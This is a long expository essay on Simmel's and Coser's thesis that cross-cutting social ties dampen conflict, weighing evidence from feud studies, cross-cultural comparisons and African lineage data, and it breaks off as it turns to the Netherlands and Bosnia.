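# Cross-cutting ties and conflict: Coser's thesis and the evidence for and against it

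## What Simmel and Coser claimed

The cross-cutting ties thesis is a claim in sociology and political science about why some divided societies stay peaceful. Any sizeable society has lines of division, which social scientists call cleavages, such as religion, language or class, along which its members may come to fight. According to the thesis, whether these cleavages coincide or cross matters more than how many there are. Where they cross, people who oppose each other over religion end up on the same side over wages or language, and the society is less likely to split into two hostile camps. The German sociologist Georg Simmel set out most of these ideas in 1908. The American sociologist Lewis Coser gave the thesis its usual form in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), and scholars have since applied it to feuds, elections and civil wars.

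### Cleavages that coincide and cleavages that cross

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, there are two ethnic groups of 50, and each follows a different religion. The two cleavages are reinforcing, meaning that they divide people the same way, so opponents in an ethnic quarrel are also opponents in a religious one. Each resident shares both ethnicity and religion with 49 others and neither with the remaining 50.

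If the town is instead mixed evenly, each of the four combinations has 25 people. The same resident then has 24 neighbours who share both her ethnicity and her religion, 25 who share only her ethnicity, 25 who share only her religion, and 25 who share neither. Ethnicity and religion now cross-cut. If the town divides by ethnicity, 25 people of her own religion are on the other side, and if it divides by religion, 25 people of her own ethnicity are. Cross-cutting ties are memberships or relationships that join people across a cleavage in this way, including churches, clubs, friendships, business partnerships and marriages. The dampening effect is the reduction in the likelihood or intensity of conflict that the thesis attributes to these ties.

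Real societies fall somewhere between the two towns, so testing the thesis requires a measure of how much cleavages cross-cut. In 1970, Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed using the share of all pairs of people who are in the same group on one cleavage but in different groups on the other. *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict* (Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) uses this measure. Rae and Taylor's measure is zero in the first town and 50/99, or just over half, in the mixed town. Joel Selway's later cross-cuttingness index runs from 0 to 1, and the mixed town would score 1. Neither measure captures salience, meaning how much a membership matters to people's conduct at a given moment. If hardly anybody in the mixed town cares about religion, the even mixing of religions may do nothing to calm an ethnic quarrel.

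### Simmel on circles and on conflict

Simmel treated overlapping memberships and conflict in separate chapters of his *Soziologie* (1908), and the thesis comes from reading the two together. The chapter on memberships, "The Intersection of Social Circles", is largely about what makes a person an individual. In Nicholas Spykman's English adaptation, *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, it opens by describing how people at first associate with whoever happens to live near them, and later seek out people like themselves across the boundaries of the older groups. The medieval villager belonged to his village and then to his lord, and had no say in either. He began to join groups for reasons of his own only with the rise of free associations.

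Chayko (2015), summarizing the chapter, describes the older pattern of memberships as concentric circles, in which people kept meeting the same few others in family, neighbourhood and church. These memberships did little to distinguish anyone, since many people had the same ones. In the newer pattern, a person might belong to a business, a scientific society and a couple of clubs, each with different members, a combination that few others share. Simmel thought such a person could express more of himself in company but lost the certainty that comes with a single membership, and that the rival claims on him might lead to conflict both within him and with other people.

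This account so far concerns the individual. It was mostly later writers who claimed that his discomfort also makes the society around him calmer. One of Simmel's own examples should have made them more cautious. The Catholic clergy recruits from every class and group, so as a body it has ties to all of them. But a man who joins it gives up his former associations, and even his name, so no individual priest keeps those ties. A census of priests' origins would therefore show an exceptionally mixed body, even though none of its members has divided loyalties.

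Simmel's essay *The Sociology of Conflict* came out in English in 1904, before the version in *Soziologie*. In it, he argued that a perfectly harmonious group could not exist and would have no stable structure if it did. He thought opposition helps hold people together, since they can put up with a tyrannical or tactless associate if they can object to him, but will leave if they can't. On a larger scale, he thought the mutual repulsion of the Indian castes helped keep each in its place and so preserved the whole order, which shows that he did not mean "good" when he called conflict "positive". Coser (1977), in *The Significance of Simmel's Work*, concluded that only withdrawal from a relationship is wholly negative, since people who fight are still dealing with each other.

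The American sociologist Edward A. Ross addressed the relation between cleavages more directly. By 1900 he had the reinforcing half of the idea, writing in an article excerpted in *Edward A. Ross on Social Control* that the "wall between classes is least passable" where it coincides with a division of race or people. His *Principles of Sociology* (1920) added the other half, that every conflict in a society interferes with the others unless their lines coincide. A society with a dozen oppositions running in all directions may therefore be in less danger of violence than one with a single split, because its quarrels stitch it together. This is the full thesis, though Ross gave more of an image than an explanation of how quarrels hold a society together.

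### Coser's restatement

Coser's book began as a doctoral dissertation at Columbia on Simmel's conflict chapter. He recalled in 1987 that he had wanted to correct the emphasis on harmony and common values in the work of Talcott Parsons, which then dominated American sociology. Coser had grown up in Weimar Germany, fled Hitler, and spent the first year of the war in a French camp for enemy aliens, and models that emphasized harmony did not match what he had seen. The book drew little attention in the 1950s but gained a readership in the 1960s, with the civil rights and student movements.

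Coser's central contrast is between rigid and flexible social structures. In a flexible structure, he wrote, "multiple conflicts crisscross each other and thereby prevent basic cleavages along one axis". Oddly, he credits further conflicts with keeping the peace here, not friendships across the lines. Within a few pages, he gave several reasons why this should work but did not separate them. They need to be considered separately because they lead to different predictions.

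One is divided loyalty, in which a person tied to both sides holds back from full commitment to either. Coser's own version is milder. He said that people with many affiliations take part in many conflicts, and so never put their whole personality into any one of them. This differs from being torn between two camps, though the result may be the same. If divided loyalty explains restraint, then restraint should vary with each person's ties. During an ethnic quarrel in the mixed town, residents who worship or do business with the other ethnic group should be slower to join in than those who don't, even in a year when nobody is arguing about religion.

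Scattered energy works by dividing people's attention, so it doesn't require friendships with people on the other side. Many small conflicts keep people from concentrating on one large one, and Coser suggested that the more conflicts a group has, the less intense each will be. The number of live disputes should therefore matter, and a thoroughly mixed town with only one dispute would get no protection from its mixing. The argument also implies that peacemakers who settle the minor disputes could make the remaining one worse.

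When alliances shift, restraint comes from calculation. Today's opponent may be a useful ally in another dispute, so it is unwise to ruin him. Coser argues that conflicts with some people produce coalitions with others, and that these coalitions cross one another because they serve different purposes. *Conflict theory*, a reference entry by Edgar and Sedgwick, puts this at the centre of his account. Leaders can do the calculating for a whole bloc, so ordinary members need not know anybody on the other side. Restraint should last as long as both sides expect further disputes in which they might want each other's help. It should fail once a single issue overrides the rest, or once one side thinks it can win for good. Simmel had already noted that such bonds can be weak, since partners against a common opponent often could not have combined for any peaceful purpose and may turn on each other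 when the struggle ends.

The idea of go-betweens comes from anthropologists who were writing about feuds in the years before Coser's book. Go-betweens have ties to both sides and press for a settlement because the fight harms them. If this is right, they should shorten fights more than they prevent them, and a few well-placed people might be enough.

A society can have some of these mechanisms without the others. If two parties trade votes in parliament but their supporters never meet, alliances shift without dividing anyone's loyalty. Two peoples who intermarry heavily but quarrel about only one thing have divided loyalties, but their energy is not scattered across several disputes. A finding that "cross-cutting ties" did or did not prevent a war is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these mechanisms the ties could have produced.

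### The conditions

Coser did not think that overlapping memberships would calm any society whatever. Four conditions run through his concluding pages.

For Coser, people must take part in their groups "segmentally", with only a part of their lives, as in a chess club that meets one evening a week rather than a sect that involves its members' whole lives. The society must also tolerate conflict and provide institutions for it, such as strikes, lawsuits and elections, so that people can press a claim when it arises and the conflict stays confined to the issue that caused it. Where a society suppresses conflict, grievances accumulate, and when they break out they do so along one major line of cleavage. Coser distinguished this toleration from what he called safety-valve institutions, which relieve tension by letting people vent their anger on a substitute target but leave its cause in place.

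Coser argued that conflict helps a group adjust its rules only when it does not challenge the group's basic values. Disputes over interests, or over goals compatible with the assumptions on which the relationship rests, meet this condition, but disputes between parties who no longer share those assumptions threaten to break the group. The group must also not be in continuous struggle with outsiders, because a group that is always fighting demands its members' full personal involvement and tolerates little dissent. Here Coser was following Simmel, who held that a group at peace can tolerate some antagonistic members, while a group at war has to force them into line or expel them.

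These conditions are sensible, but they make the thesis harder to test. The one about basic values causes the most trouble, because after any civil war a defender can cite the war itself as evidence that the dispute touched basic values. A useful test has to specify beforehand which disputes do. Secession and the question of whose religion the state upholds seem obvious candidates, and civil wars are often fought over them. On a strict reading, Coser made no claim about such disputes. Most of those who later tested his thesis on civil wars have read him more broadly, probably rightly, given how general his language is about a society splitting along one axis.

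The condition about institutions raises a different worry, which is that countries might be peaceful only because people trust their courts, unions and elections, and might have many cross-cutting associations as a by-product.

### "The closer the group, the more intense the conflict"

In the same few pages, Coser also held that the closer the group, the more intense the conflict. This looks like the reverse of the thesis, because if ties make people close, more ties should mean worse conflict.

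Coser also took from Simmel the idea that conflict is more bitter between parties who are close or alike, which Simmel had argued at length. Simmel noted that old Hebrew law allowed a man two wives but forbade him to marry two sisters, on the assumption that sisters would be more jealous of each other. He also argued that small neighbouring states with nearly identical concerns hate each other more than great nations that have little to do with one another. Soon after the Protestants broke with Rome, Lutherans and Reformed fell out over points Simmel thought trivial, and some people said it was easier to get along with the Papists. In Bern in 1875, the pope would not let Catholics hold their service in a church used by the Old Catholics, who were close to Rome in nearly everything, but he let them use a Reformed one.

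Simmel gave two explanations for why conflict can be more intense between people who are close. First, people who are alike in most respects feel any remaining difference sharply, and because they are used to dealing with each other as whole persons, a quarrel over a trifle soon spreads to the rest of their relationship. Second, each party to a feud inside a group sees the other as a danger to the group and hates him for that as well as for whatever started the feud.

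Coser reconciles the proposition with the thesis by arguing that they concern different kinds of tie. In his account, ties sharpen conflict in a close-knit group because people see one another constantly and put their whole selves into a few relationships. Ties dampen conflict in an open society, where people have many of them and each involves only a small part of the person. Simmel had laid the basis for this argument by observing that we meet a person quite unlike ourselves only in a single transaction, so a quarrel with him, and its settlement, tend to stay within that transaction.

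This works well enough for clubs and trade unions, but it is much less convincing for marriage and kinship, which are central to a good deal of the later argument. A marriage between two hostile clans is a cross-cutting tie, but it is also about as far from segmental as a tie can get. It is unclear from Coser's conclusion whether such a marriage should reduce conflict or intensify it.

Part of the difficulty is that "conflict" covers both how often people fight and how hard. Coser thought that close groups suppress their quarrels because an open fight would endanger something precious, and that the fight is the worse for the delay when it comes. A close tie might then make fighting rarer and also more savage, in which case somebody who counts wars and somebody who counts the dead could reach opposite verdicts on the same ties. (Simmel was less sure about the suppression. He thought that people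 who are certain of their attachment may quarrel quite freely, and that those who avoid every dispute are often the ones who doubt it.)

Simmel also described a case that is hard to reconcile with Coser's idea that a conflict confined to its issue will be mild. In 1894 organized labour in Berlin boycotted the city's breweries. Both sides avoided personal attacks, and two of the leaders published their views in the same journal, where they agreed on the facts and disagreed only about what followed from them. The conflict was as segmental as one could be, yet Simmel counted it among the most intense local struggles of the decade. He thought that removing the personal element had made both sides more stubborn, since each was now fighting for a cause larger than itself. The boycott was hard fought but fell well short of killing. Still, it suggests that partial involvement limits what people fight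 about more reliably than how determined they are.

### From sociology to a theory of democracy

The American scholars of politics David Truman, Robert Dahl and Seymour Martin Lipset used the thesis to explain why some democracies last. James Madison had made a similar argument in 1787, when he expected the variety of factions in a large republic to keep any one of them from oppressing the rest. Gordon and colleagues sort the literature on the thesis into two strands. Lipset's is sociological. In *Political Man* (1960) he argued that people whose groups all push them towards the same political choice are less likely to tolerate other opinions, while people pulled in several directions have an interest in keeping political conflict mild. Like Coser, he relied on divided loyalty, but he put more emphasis on the strain it causes.

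The political strand, associated with Truman and Dahl, holds that people give up on a constitution when they expect to lose forever. If cleavages cross, a group that is out of power can hope to find partners on another issue and gain power later, so it has a reason to keep following the rules. This is the mechanism of shifting alliances applied to a legislature.

Gordon and colleagues built a model to test the political version. Three factions of equal size care about two issues, so each faction's preferred policy is a point on a plane. The two factions closest to each other form a majority and set policy halfway between them. The third is more disaffected the further that policy lies from its own point. If faction A is at (0, 0) and B and C are both at (1, 1), B and C govern, and A is √2, or about 1.41, from the policy. If C moves to (0, 1), it agrees with A on one issue and with B on the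 other. C can then ally with either of them, and the faction left out is only √1.25, or about 1.12, from the policy. In this example, the excluded faction is less disaffected when the divisions cross, as Truman and Dahl would expect.

The result depends on disagreement being all or nothing. Positions could instead vary by degree, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (−2, 2). A and B govern from (½, ½), about 2.92 away from C. No two factions agree exactly on either issue, so the Rae and Taylor measure is zero. If C moves to (−2, 1), it agrees with B on the second issue, the measure rises to one third, and C's distance falls to about 2.55. If C moves to (0, 4) instead, it agrees with A on the first issue and the measure again rises to one third, but C's distance grows to about 3.54 because it is now much farther from A and B on the second issue. In this toy model, the number of shared positions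 can rise along with the anger that sharing them is supposed to reduce.

The theorists disagreed about salience. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1972 that a second cleavage can help only if it matters politically. Dahl had written in 1966 that cross-cutting brings conciliation only where some cleavages matter less than others. The two claims are compatible, but together they imply that cross-cutting helps only within a fairly narrow range. The second cleavage has to matter enough to make people hesitate, but not so much that it causes a separate conflict. When Gordon and colleagues varied the weight of the two issues in their model, with one coalition deciding both, disaffection sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

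American politics before the Civil War shows how cross-cutting divisions can stop restraining conflict. From 1828 the national parties fought mainly over the tariff and a national bank, and the Whig party had both pro-slavery and anti-slavery members, so the division over slavery cut across party lines. By 1854 slavery had displaced economics as the main issue. The Whigs collapsed, the openly anti-slavery Republicans replaced them, and war came seven years later. Bankers and planters still agreed about tariffs, but that agreement now mattered much less.

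### What would count against the thesis

The thesis is about likelihood, so a single war in a well-mixed society does not refute it. The evidence would count against it if societies with dense ties across their main cleavage went to war about as often as those without, especially if the ties were of the partial kind Coser had in mind and the societies had tolerated open disputes beforehand. A single case could still count against a particular mechanism if people with friends and relations on the other side joined the fighting as readily as neighbours who had none.

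The opposite pattern, peace without cross-cutting ties, would show that ties are not necessary for peace, though they might still help. Something else can keep the peace, such as a bargain among leaders in Arend Lijphart's account of the Netherlands. The more such cases there are, the less reason there is to credit ties with the peace in places that have both.

The most serious difficulty for the thesis is that peace may produce cross-cutting ties, since people marry, trade and found clubs across a line when they are not afraid of those on the other side. In that case ties and peace would occur together everywhere, but adding more ties would not reduce conflict. Coser's own theory partly supports this. If groups in continuous struggle demand total commitment and drive out the half-committed, then conflict destroys cross-cutting ties, and a war-torn society will have few of them however many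 it had before. Coser conceded the general point when he remarked that types of conflict and types of social structure "are not independent variables". Comparing peaceful and violent societies at one moment therefore can't show whether ties cause peace or peace causes ties. Better evidence would come from ties recorded before the conflict began, ties that people did not choose for themselves, or a comparison within one conflict between people who had such ties and people who had none.

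## Feuds and warfare in small-scale societies

The anthropologists who first described go-betweens worked in societies without police, courts or rulers. In such societies, a killing can start a feud, in which the dead man's kin and the killer's kin are enemies until another death or a payment settles it. Yet people in these societies mostly don't destroy each other through revenge. The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued in *The Peace in the Feud* (1955) that they hold back because too many of them have ties to the other side.

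### How the Nuer settled a killing

Gluckman took his main example from *The Nuer* (1940), the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's account of about a year spent living among the Nuer, who herd cattle in what is now South Sudan. In that time, Evans-Pritchard never heard anyone bring a case before a tribunal. A man with a grievance, such as a goat eating his millet or someone borrowing a dance ornament without asking, challenged his opponent to fight. Senior men without scars from a club or spear were rare.

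After a killing, the killer went straight to the home of a leopard-skin chief, a ritual figure who had no power to give orders. The chief cut the killer's arm to let out the dead man's blood and took him in, since nobody could shed blood in a chief's homestead. The dead man's kin watched from time to time in case he came out. Some weeks later, when tempers had cooled a little, the chief found out what cattle the killer's family had and asked the dead man's family to accept them. Honour required the family to refuse, so the chief insisted, sometimes threatening a curse, until they gave way and said they were taking the cattle only to honour him. In theory the killer's family owed forty to fifty head. They could move about fairly safely once they had paid some twenty, and the rest might take years.

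Distant relatives on the father's side and relatives through women helped the chief urge the family to accept. Evans-Pritchard explains that these people would receive none of the cattle, so they had no need to be stubborn, while kinship gave them a right to be heard. As go-betweens, they also let a proud family back down without shame. Some people with ties to both sides were also safe from revenge. The avengers could kill any close kinsman of the killer in the male line, but not his cousins through his mother or through his father's sister, who belonged to other lineages.

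The settlement was closer to a truce than a reconciliation. The chief formally announced that the feud had ended, but the Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends". The dead man's kin used some of the cattle to marry a wife in his name, and prayed that she would bear a son to avenge him. Close kin of the killer and the dead man might refuse to eat together for a generation or two.

These ways of settling feuds worked less well as the distance between the parties grew. If a man killed a neighbour, his family often handed over a cow at once to keep the peace. If he wounded someone from a nearby village with a spear, his people sent the wounded man's family the spear, so that they could treat it with magic, and a sheep to sacrifice. Villages combined into larger and larger sections of a tribe, and unsettled feuds accumulated between these sections. Members of the largest sections agreed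 that they should compensate each other for killings but felt little need to do so. Members of different tribes neither offered nor expected compensation.

Evans-Pritchard thought that the Nuer fought most often within a village or between neighbouring ones. But men of the same village used clubs, third parties could not join in, and bystanders generally pulled the fighters apart. When men of different villages fought, they used spears and every adult man took part. He also warned against assuming that people who settled quickly had been less angry. Coser's account suggests that close groups should fight rarely but savagely. The Nuer seem to have done nearly the opposite, fighting their neighbours often but under rules that limited the damage.

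Gluckman turned these observations into a general theory in a radio lecture based on two of Evans-Pritchard's books. He thought that customs everywhere make social ties more complicated than they need to be, dividing people in one respect and reuniting them in another. He expected this even in a community of little more than a thousand people on a remote Pacific island. A man's duties to his father's kin, his wife's kin and his neighbours conflict, and in Gluckman's phrase they "strike at the strength of his loyalty to any one group".

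In a later exchange in *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, Okamura and Glickman argued over whether Gluckman had said that scattering the men of a lineage across the country reduces conflict. Okamura thought this misrepresented Gluckman, and read him as saying that conflicting allegiances keep a dispute from spreading, mainly at the lowest, local levels. That claim is much more modest and fits the Nuer better.

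### A killing among the Plateau Tonga

The Plateau Tonga are farmers in what is now southern Zambia. Before colonial rule they had no central government, and they too expected kin to avenge a killing. In *Social Control and Vengeance in Plateau Tonga Society*, Elizabeth Colson (1953) followed what happened after a man from one clan killed a man from another.

The Tonga trace descent through women, so a child belongs to the mother's clan. Because nobody may marry within their own clan, a husband and wife always belong to different clans, and a man's children never belong to his clan. A wife usually moves to her husband's village, so the members of each clan are scattered, and every village contains people from several clans.

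After the killing, the dead man's maternal relatives had a duty to seek revenge on, or compensation from, the killer's maternal relatives. The two groups broke off ordinary dealings, and the killer's relatives had reason to stay away from anywhere the dead man's relatives lived. This was hard because many members of the two groups were neighbours and some were married to each other.

The rules of descent put certain people in a bad position. A woman from the killer's clan, married to a man from the victim's clan, lived among people who had a claim against her relatives. Her children belonged to her clan, so her husband's kin had a claim against his children's clan. A man from the victim's clan whose father came from the killer's clan had obligations to both clans. Neighbours from neither clan had no part in the debt, but they still had to farm and drink beer with people who would no longer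 meet each other. In Colson's account, all these people pressed the killer's kin to offer compensation and the victim's kin to accept it, because until then their households and friendships could not go back to normal. The two sides moved towards payment, and nobody took a life in revenge.

The Tonga case is better evidence for the thesis than most of what the Nuer told Evans-Pritchard, because it follows particular people through an actual dispute. Tonga ties are also less open to the suspicion that peaceful people simply chose to form them. Nobody picks a clan at birth, and the ban on marrying within it forces everyone to marry into another. (A family could still avoid marrying into a clan it was on bad terms with, so some choice remains.)

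This is only one case, though, and it took place under British rule. The colonial courts could punish a killer, which did not settle the debt between the two groups of kin, but they could also punish anyone who took revenge. So the dead man's relatives had a good reason to accept cattle whether or not their in-laws begged them to. Cross-cutting ties seem to explain who pressed for a settlement and how insistently, but it is less clear that there would have been more killing without them.

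### Neighbourliness and fear

Both cross-cutting ties and the need to cooperate weaken with distance. People who live in the same village have to share water, pasture and work, so they have a reason to make up even if no marriages link them. Evans-Pritchard wrote that a feud between nearby villages soon ended both because the two sides had to mix and because they were sure to have ties of kinship and marriage. Separating these explanations would require comparing neighbours who intermarried with neighbours who did not. On this question, he reports only the Nuer's view that a feud is unlikely to develop between two groups that have intermarried a great deal.

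Fear may also have done a lot to keep the peace. Evans-Pritchard concluded that a Nuer very rarely got redress except by force or the threat of it. People could recite a list of payments for injuries, such as ten cattle for a broken leg and two for a girl's broken teeth, but the only such payments he recorded came through government courts. The Nuer told him that an injured man would be paid if his kin were strong enough to retaliate. He had heard that a leopard-skin chief could settle lesser disputes, such as the theft of a cow, but had never seen it happen and thought it very rare. He believed that a person's life and property were protected mainly by others' fear of starting a blood-feud.

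Colson came to a similar view of the Tonga. In *Tradition and Contract* (1974), she argued that some peoples who look gentle and cooperative to a visitor behave that way to avoid offending neighbours they think are dangerous.

I doubt that fear explains everything, and there is one set of observations that it handles badly.

 

The quarrels over cattle that Evans-Pritchard witnessed within a village or camp all concerned obligations between relatives or in-laws, and each ended without the need for threats when one man gave way because of his relationship to the other. Fear and ties probably worked together, with fear making a settlement attractive and ties providing people who could arrange one. Such ties were scarcer beyond the neighbourhood.

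### What war did to the ties between Nuer and Dinka

The Nuer and their neighbours the Dinka have long fought and mixed with each other. Nuer raided Dinka for cattle and saw nothing wrong in it. They also took Dinka into their communities, and Evans-Pritchard wrote that an adopted Dinka counted as a brother in dealings with outsiders. British administrators tried to keep the two peoples apart but eventually failed because too many ties linked them. Evans-Pritchard did his fieldwork in the early 1930s, while the policy was in force, so he may have made the two peoples look more separate than they usually were.

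In August 1991 the Sudan People's Liberation Army, the main rebel force in the south, split into two factions, one led by John Garang, a Dinka, and the other by Riek Machar, a Nuer. Machar mobilized Nuer herders for a devastating attack on the Dinka around Bor, Garang's home area. *Sudan's Prolonged Second Civil War* (Jok and Hutchinson 1999) traced the ethnic violence that followed in the countryside to this struggle between leaders. Both peoples had previously observed moral limits on how they fought each other. Sharon Hutchinson's *Nuer Ethnicity Militarized* described how abruptly they abandoned those limits after 1991.

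The war also undermined the procedure for settling a killing. In *Nuer Dilemmas* (1996), Hutchinson reported that commanders had encouraged Nuer fighters to treat deaths in a "government war" differently from deaths in a local feud. A man who killed in a government war did not need to fear pollution from the dead man's blood, and his family did not owe cattle. With no pollution to fear, he had no reason to go to a leopard-skin chief, and relatives with ties to both sides had no debt to negotiate.

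Marriages and adoptions already linked Nuer and Dinka in 1991, but they did not stop the violence. These ties had not gradually died out beforehand, so a defender of the thesis cannot blame their absence. When leaders fell out, people with relatives on the other side found that those relatives protected them much less than before. This is what one would expect from Coser's condition about continuous struggle, but the ties still failed when people most needed them.

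Hutchinson and Pendle, in *Violence, legitimacy, and prophecy*, studied two powerful prophets among the western Nuer between 2005 and 2014. One of them, Gatdeang Dit, rejected all violent aggression and encouraged peace and intermarriage with the Dinka. Because he promoted both, it is hard to tell whether intermarriage led to peace or the reverse.

### Comparisons across many societies

Cases like these can show how ties work, but anthropologists who look for go-betweens will usually find some. Around 1960, researchers began coding published descriptions of many societies to look for patterns. Few of those descriptions counted cross-cutting ties, so much of this work used where couples live after marriage as a proxy.

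In a patrilocal society, a wife moves to her husband's community, so fathers, sons and brothers stay together and can quickly gather to defend one of their own. In a matrilocal society, the husband moves, so brothers end up in different communities and a man who attacks the next village may have to fight his own brother. If the thesis is right, matrilocal societies should have less internal fighting.

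H. U. E. Thoden van Velzen and W. van Wetering tested this in *Residence, Power Groups and Intra-Societal Aggression* (1960). Localized groups of male kin were associated with more aggression within the society, according to Grueter and White's summary in *On the emergence of large-scale human social integration* (2014). Keith and Charlotte Otterbein found much the same for feuding in *An Eye for an Eye, a Tooth for a Tooth* (1965), which compared 50 societies. They treated patrilocal residence and polygyny as signs that related men lived together, and feuding was more common where these were present. Central government alone did not reduce feuding; it seemed to do so only in societies that were also at war, perhaps because rulers then had more reason to step in.

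In *The Conditions Favoring Matrilocal versus Patrilocal Residence* (1971), Melvin and Carol Ember confirmed that patrilocal societies tended to have fighting close to home, but they argued that the fighting might cause the residence pattern, because a family that expects an attack from the next village will want to keep its sons nearby. Residence was more often matrilocal where people fought only distant enemies and women did much of the work of getting food. A correlation between residence and warfare can't distinguish their explanation from the earlier one, and most of the older evidence has this problem.

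Studies of marriage have given the thesis less support. Gay Kang tested Gluckman's idea in *Conflicting Loyalties Theory* (1976) and found no support for it. Grueter and White report that her 1979 comparison of feuding in societies that married outside their group and societies that married within it did not support the theory either. They also cite David Hayano's work on the Tauna Awa of New Guinea, where exchanging wives had no visible calming effect. However, Raymond Kelly found in a sample of foraging societies that warfare was relatively infrequent where more than 60 per cent of marriages were between local communities.

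Grueter and White ran their own test on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies chosen to represent the world's regions and cultures, to predict how often communities within the same society fought each other. Their measure of intermarriage had five levels, from societies in which at least 90 per cent of marriages were within the community to those in which at most 10 per cent were. They also included trade in food, war with outsiders and patrilocal residence, and allowed for neighbouring societies often copying each other. Intermarriage did not predict how often communities fought. The effect of trade fell just short of statistical significance. External war and patrilocal residence had a strong effect in combination, and Grueter and White count the absence of that combination among the things that discourage fighting between communities.

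This is strong evidence against the idea that marriage makes peace, but the measure has a weakness. It records how many people marry outside their community, but not whom they marry. A village might send all its daughters to a reliable ally and fight everyone else. Or it might both intermarry with and fight a neighboring village because the two are close together. Robert LeVine reported a saying among the Gusii of Kenya that they marry the people they fight. In both situations, a high rate of outside marriage would be little evidence of whether a particular marriage restrained anyone.

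One possible reason residence predicts fighting better than marriage does is that a tie restrains violence mainly when the person who has it can refuse to take part. In patrilocal societies, women are the ones who move, and in many of these societies they had little say over whether to fight. In matrilocal societies, the men, who do the fighting, have brothers and fathers in other villages. This explanation would fit the Nuer and Tonga evidence reasonably well, although the Embers' objection still applies.

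The political scientist Marc Howard Ross measured cross-cutting ties more directly. In *Internal and External Conflict and Violence* (1985) and *The Culture of Conflict* (1993), he studied 90 pre-industrial societies and compared explanations of conflict based on social structure, including cross-cutting ties, with explanations based on the dispositions people acquire in childhood, for example through harsh or affectionate treatment. Societies with stronger ties tended to have less internal conflict, as the thesis predicts. But Ross thought upbringing did more to determine how violent a society was overall, while social structure helped determine whether people directed that violence at insiders or outsiders.

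### Lineages that leave nobody in the middle

The most careful of these comparisons, *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Moscona, Nunn and Robinson, 2020), examines societies in which loyalties are nested rather than cross-cutting. In a segmentary lineage society, people trace their descent through one line, and each branch of the family tree acts as a political unit. For example, sixteen men descended from one founder might form two branches of eight, each of which splits into fours and then into pairs. A quarrel between men from different pairs in the same four sets two against two. If the men come from different fours in the same branch, the quarrel sets four against four. If they come from different branches, it involves all sixteen, and no man belongs to both sides.

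Moscona and colleagues used ethnographies, mostly from the 1940s to the 1970s, to classify 145 African ethnic groups, 74 with segmentary lineages and 71 without. They then counted the deadly incidents in each group's territory between 1997 and 2014. The segmentary groups had 104 to 116 per cent more incidents, depending on which other differences between groups the researchers controlled for. The ethnographies predate this violence, so it can't have produced the social structures they describe. Older conflicts might have, but the result held up when the study controlled for fighting before the nineteenth century.

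They also compared 68 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one had segmentary lineages. They divided the land near each shared border into 10 km by 10 km squares and checked whether conflict changed at the border. Soil, climate and distance from the capital should be nearly the same on both sides, so a jump in conflict there is more likely to reflect a difference between the groups. Conflict did jump at the border, in the same direction as in the main result. Other differences between neighbouring groups did not produce a jump.

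Segmentary organization had a large effect on how long conflicts lasted, but a much smaller and often statistically insignificant effect on whether new ones started. The difference between segmentary and other societies was larger for retaliatory attacks than for other attacks, and larger for conflicts with more deaths. This is roughly what one would expect where go-betweens are scarce or have little influence, if go-betweens shorten fights more than they prevent them.

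Moscona and colleagues treat the Nuer as a textbook segmentary society and mention the Tonga as an example of a different arrangement, in which people join a village and can leave it for another. This is awkward for Gluckman, because his argument covers both peoples and the classification separates them in the respect that matters to it. The Nuer married outside their clans, so they did have relatives on the other side of most local quarrels, but their duty to the male line came first. Evans-Pritchard called vengeance the most binding obligation of paternal kinship. The African results may therefore reflect the effect of one loyalty outranking all the others more than the number of ties people have.

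The data have some limits. Most reports of violence don't name the ethnic groups involved, so Moscona and colleagues had to assign incidents to groups by place. They could match only about 9 per cent of incidents to a group by name, though the pattern was similar among those. Larger and more centralized peoples are also somewhat overrepresented, because anthropologists wrote more about them.

### Peace at home and war abroad

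Even if cross-cutting ties bring peace within a society, its neighbours may not benefit. Robert Murphy made this argument about the Mundurucú of the Brazilian Amazon in *Intergroup Hostility and Social Cohesion* (1957). The Mundurucú traced descent through men, but husbands moved to their wives' villages, so the men of a clan lived throughout Mundurucú territory. Fighting between villages would have set close kinsmen against each other, and the Mundurucú did not fight among themselves. But men from several villages travelled long distances together to raid other peoples and take heads.

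Murphy thought that raiding gave the men an outlet for anger that they could not express at home, an idea that resembles Coser's safety valve. LeVine and Donald Campbell, who reviewed theories of group hostility in *Ethnocentrism* (1972), drew a simpler conclusion, that villages can combine their forces against outsiders if ties prevent them from fighting each other. If Murphy was right, people who stop raiding should start quarrelling at home, whereas on LeVine and Campbell's account they could stay at peace. The Mundurucú had given up raiding decades before Murphy arrived, but the rubber trade was also breaking up their villages, so their later history can't show which explanation is right.

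The Nuer show that people can unite against outsiders without first making peace among themselves. Evans-Pritchard reported that a section with unsettled feuds would put them aside when it fought another section, and take them up again later. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, whom Moscona and colleagues quote, considered segmentary lineages very effective for attacking other tribes. Societies with nested loyalties can therefore raise a large force about as well as those with crossing ones. Since a society can be dangerous to its neighbours without cross-cutting ties, the Mundurucú's ties may not be what made them dangerous.

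In Ross's 90 societies, internal and external conflict tended to rise together, so peace at home did not generally go with war abroad. Societies with strong cross-cutting ties were more likely to be exceptions, with little violence at home and more of it abroad, which gives Murphy some support. The African data show no such trade-off for segmentary lineages, since groups that had them saw more local fighting and also more fighting between rebels and the government. However, Moscona and colleagues found no sign that living next to a segmentary group increased conflict in a neighbour's territory, which doesn't fit well with Sahlins's picture of a predatory organization, at least in recent decades.

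Two cases that Grueter and White mention suggest that ties among communities do not determine whether those communities make war on outsiders. The Iroquois of North America and the peoples of the upper Xingu river in Brazil both married widely across their communities and kept the peace among themselves. The Iroquois formed a confederation for mutual defence, and in the 1640s its members destroyed the neighbouring Huron confederacy. The Xingu peoples, who each specialized in goods such as pottery or salt and traded them with one another, have no comparable record of conquest.

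## The Netherlands and Bosnia: two cases against the thesis

The Netherlands was peaceful in the mid-twentieth century even though its people had few ties across their main divisions. Bosnia went to war in 1992 even though many of its people had neighbours, colleagues and in-laws in other ethnic groups. At face value, these cases show that cross-cutting ties are neither necessary nor sufficient for peace. The thesis is about likelihood, so two exceptions do not refute it, but both cases have been studied closely enough to show which of its mechanisms were present.

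### The Dutch pillars

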